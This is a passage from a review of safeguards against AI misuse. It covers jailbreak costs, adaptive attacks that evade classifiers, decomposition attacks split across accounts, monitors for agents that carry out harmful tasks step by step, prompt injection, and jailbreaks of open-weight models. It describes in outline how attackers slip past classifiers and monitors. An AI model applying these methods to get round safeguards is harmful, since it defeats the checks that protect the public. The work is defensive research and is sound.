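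Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which the more capable models decoded better. Role-play and prompt injection reduced Haiku 4.5's performance much more than that of the larger models, which usually lost less than 10%. Playing a character therefore only slightly impairs a capable model's answers.

The tax is higher when a task needs more reasoning. Averaged across the models, the relative loss was 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. In a preliminary experiment with an agent task, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%. A weapons project resembles a long task more than a set of test questions, so the tax may still provide some protection there.

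Small reductions in the chance of success at each step can also add up. In the hypothetical ten-step weapons project from Anthropic's first classifier study, a relative reduction of 7.7% at every step would lower a non-expert's chance of finishing from 60% to 27%, and a reduction of 33.1% would lower it to 1%. But with three tries at each step, a non-expert facing the 7.7% reduction would finish 98% of the time.

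A determined attacker may be able to jailbreak a model with almost no loss in its performance. Zhu and colleagues report that an automated adaptive attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92% to 100% of test prompts, with a relative performance loss of under 5%. However, they used only 25 prompts and counted an evasion whenever the classifier let an exchange through, whatever the model had answered. They could measure the loss only on harmless questions, which they used as a stand-in for harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on this loss, known as the jailbreak tax, in a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release. This is sound advice even if the exact figures are off, since an attacker can choose the jailbreak that reduces performance least.

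### Responding to attacks that adapt

An adaptive attack usually fails many times before it works. A classifier that judges each exchange separately makes no use of those failures, but a developer can look for patterns across requests, act against the accounts involved and retrain the classifier.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares requests across accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. Another model converts the request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts with similar meanings close together. If $e$ is the new request's embedding and $c_j$ is the center of cluster $j$, the system picks the cluster with the highest similarity:

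$$j^\star = \arg\max_j\; e \cdot c_j.$$

If even that similarity is too low, the request starts a new cluster. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests. When their combined score is high enough, a language model reads them together and decides whether to block the new request.

Suppose a filter blocks any request that scores above 0.8, and a cluster needs a combined score of 2.5 to trigger a review. Five related requests that each score 0.5, sent from five accounts, would get past the filter but together trigger a review. The system rarely runs the more compute-intensive language model, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

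The researchers designed the monitor for attacks spread across accounts, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks. Six red-teamers who knew exactly how it worked attacked successive versions for two months. They tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak, even after switching accounts, and the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions.

Banning an account is useful if a new one is hard to get. Retraining the classifier defends against the attack from any account, including ones the developer hasn't linked to the attacker. The AI Security Institute credits some of the recent progress in safeguards to companies finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. But a developer can retrain only against attacks it has noticed, and an automated attacker can start searching again once the new classifier is in place.

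These measures help when at least one exchange is suspicious. The remaining gaps are harder to close because a classifier can label every exchange correctly under its rules and still let the harm through, or because the developer no longer controls whether a classifier runs.

### Harmful projects made of harmless requests

Suppose a member of the book club wants its chatbot to reveal the murderer. The member asks which suspects are left-handed, who had a key to the greenhouse, and who was away on the night of the storm. Each answer is harmless alone, but together they identify the housekeeper. An exchange classifier might detect this if all three questions came up in one conversation, but it can't if they are asked in separate conversations. Blocking each question individually would frustrate readers who only want to know about the greenhouse key.

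In a decomposition attack, an attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps the attacker in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that strong models usually refused and weak models usually got wrong. A weak model without safeguards then split each question into harmless-looking ones, put those to a strong model, and worked out an answer from the replies.

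GPT-5 gave the correct answer to 1.3% of the questions when asked directly and to 45.3% when the weak model divided them. An improved version of the attack reached 50.6%. The 1.3% reflects refusals, and an attacker could do better by guessing. The fairer comparison is with the weak model alone, which scored close to chance:

$$\text{uplift} = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}}.$$

By that measure, the attack still helped considerably, although GPT-5 answered only about half of the smaller questions.

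The smaller questions were also hard to detect. The researchers scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The guard model Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on divided questions. Training it on examples of each raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

The proposed remedy is to judge the user's history. The system keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model read them together. If the model finds a pattern of misuse, the system denies the user's later requests. With a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the most recent ones, because harmless messages can push harmful ones out of a record of recent prompts. Still, diluting the harmful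 prompts with enough harmless ones raised false positives sharply.

This remedy works only when all the requests come from one identifiable user. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the service can't link an attacker's accounts. If three accounts each ask the book club's chatbot one of the three questions, they could belong to three curious readers or to one person who will combine the answers. The service receives the same messages either way, so no analysis of those messages can reveal which is true.

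They tested this with 91 programming tasks that language models refuse. The tasks needed 365 separate pieces, or about four each, and the researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. Suppose a defense can't distinguish an attacker's requests from these and blocks 1% of both at random. An attacker who needs four pieces gets them all with probability

$$0.99^4 \approx 96\%,$$

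and with a second try at each piece, the probability rises to 99.96%.

The actual defenses did about as badly. The researchers allowed each one to block at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of tasks the defenses hadn't been tuned for, those that stayed within these limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them by the second. Even a defense given perfect information about what each request provided, which treated all users as one group, had to block more than a fifth of the matching harmless requests to stop every attack.

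Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a cross-account monitor. In their own tests, an ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks carried out in one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1, the cross-account monitor caught 65.8% of the distributed attacks and the best ordinary monitor caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%.

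That gain is real but modest, and it came with many false positives. With 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a 1.47% false-positive rate means wrongly interrupting about 400 harmless conversations. Harmful conversations are much rarer than 1 in 100 in ordinary use, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. An attack also counted as caught if the monitor blocked any harmful request in it, even if the attacker had already obtained most of the pieces.

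The two studies disagree partly because they used different harmless traffic. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web conversations, where related fragments of a cyberattack stand out. Sun and colleagues included many harmless requests for exactly the pieces the attacker needed. They constructed these requests and the programming tasks for the study, so it's unclear how often real traffic makes attacks that hard to detect.

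Sun and colleagues conclude that a defender needs evidence from outside the messages, or some control over what people can do with the answers. A service could link accounts more reliably, make new ones harder to create, or restrict powerful tools to approved uses. These measures would make anonymous use more difficult, even for people with good reasons for it.

### Harms the rules leave out

A classifier can also apply its rules correctly and still let through harm that they don't cover. The constitution behind the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Showing such a classifier more of the conversation wouldn't help it block other harms, since it has no instruction to block them.

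Refusal training is supposed to handle many of these cases, but it is much easier to get past, which helps explain the gap Davies reported between five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for others. Safeguards can also be patchy within a protected subject. The AI Security Institute found that models sometimes answered malicious requests without a jailbreak in a category that otherwise had safeguards.

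The obvious remedy is to add rules and retrain any classifier that doesn't read its policy afresh each time, but each addition brings more false positives. If 20 classifiers each wrongly block 0.05% of traffic and err independently, together they will wrongly block about 1%. The AI Security Institute suggests that a category with few harmless uses is easier to defend, so the number of false positives will also vary by subject. Instructions for a nerve agent should be easier to block than advice on writing a persuasive email, which a fraudster and a charity may both want.

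Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that nobody can know every harmful aim in advance, so tests based on known harms probably overestimate real safety. Developers can at least look for harms they have missed by rewarding red-teamers for finding harms the current rules don't cover, as well as for jailbreaks that elicit prohibited behavior.

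### Agents whose separate steps look ordinary

AI agents can do harm through a series of actions without producing dangerous text. An agent might read a table, copy some rows to a file and send the file to an address. Each step is routine office work, and whether the sequence is theft depends on whose data it is and who receives it. A classifier that examines one step in isolation may lack the information to tell.

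In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty organizations. They split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven agents on 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying audit records and stealing documents, in a simulated workplace with databases, messaging and file storage. Each agent received the tasks both whole and divided into about six steps. In the divided version, the agent's conversation history was erased after every step, and only its changes to the workplace's files and records carried over.

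Six of the seven agents, including ones running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole. When the tasks were split into steps, these agents refused at least one step in only 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks, and their rate of full success rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Three guard models that checked the steps one at a time labeled about 97% of the steps harmless. People who reviewed a sample agreed with at least 94% of the labels, so the labels were mostly right for individual steps.

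When a divided task failed, it was usually because the agent had made a mistake, such as using a service incorrectly. Safety refusals accounted for at most 32.1% of these failures. Mistakes are poor protection, because agents are likely to make fewer of them as they improve. However, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 completed fewer tasks than their smaller counterparts, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers attributed to overthinking.

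One remedy is to have a monitor follow the whole session and judge what the agent does. Pramod and colleagues tested this on about 6,200 simulated sessions. In some, the user split a harmful task into steps. In others, the user was innocent and the harmful instruction came from something the agent read, such as an email (prompt injection). The table shows results for four monitors that used the same language model. A flag counts as timely if the monitor raises it between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completes the harm.

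| What the monitor judges | AUC, divided tasks | Timely first flag, divided tasks | AUC, prompt injection | Timely first flag, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest action, without the history | 0.90 | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| Intent of the requests, with the history | 0.96 | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold |
| Latest action, with the history | 0.95 | 43% | 0.985 | 95% |
| Suspicious quotations picked from the history | 0.95 | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

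Judging the intent of the requests worked well when the user was the attacker but was almost useless against prompt injection. Given the same history, a monitor that judged the agent's latest action detected both kinds of attack well. This resembles the argument for ignoring the persona, since the monitor can catch a harmful action without first identifying who wanted it.

Timing was much worse for divided tasks. The monitors that judged actions placed their first flag in the right interval in only 33% to 50% of the harmful sessions, mostly because they flagged too early. This measure is somewhat strict, since an early flag still prevents the harm. But many early flags fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and stopping agents at that stage would also interrupt legitimate work. Most of the models tested as monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of the sessions in which the agent refused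 the harmful step, even when it refused at the first opportunity.

The results also depend on conditions that favored the monitors. The thresholds allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless sessions, which would be too many if each alarm stopped the agent. One language model wrote all the agents' actions and simulated all their tools, and nobody tried to fool the monitors in the main test. If an attacker divides the steps among separate sessions, as Kothamasu and colleagues did, a monitor that reads only one session will miss part of the task. Defending against this requires records that link the sessions, or limits on what an agent can do without approval.

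### Models that anyone can download

All the classifiers and monitors described so far need someone to run them. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), users can run the model without these safeguards. Refusal training and representation rerouting come with the weights, but users can retrain the model. The AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can remove trained refusals cheaply.

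One group of testers needed about 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one. FAR.AI obtained a similar result with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model blocked every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

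The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of effort. The quickest was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged. FAR.AI ran the whole test through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added classifiers or blocked a jailbreak that was already public, so the results partly reflect weak safeguards on that service. Because the weights are open, DeepSeek also can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. Struppek and colleagues warn that a jailbreak for such a copy can keep working indefinitely.

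Open models also make the other gaps worse. An attacker can use one to divide a project, send only the harmless-looking pieces to a stronger closed model, and combine the answers. In tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises alone. When it directed copies of GPT-5.2 that weren't given the overall aim, together they solved 36.7% to 40.0%.

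One proposed remedy is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The AI Security Institute reports early evidence that this can keep out some harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but it's unclear how precisely developers can target the harmful ones. Filtering can't stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt. It should work best for specialized facts and less well for hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

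Safeguards on closed models can still provide time to prepare. In December 2025, the institute cited outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the closed models are well defended, governments and companies have roughly that long before anyone can download a model with the same abilities. They could use the time to repair software flaws that the new models can find, for example, or to tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders.
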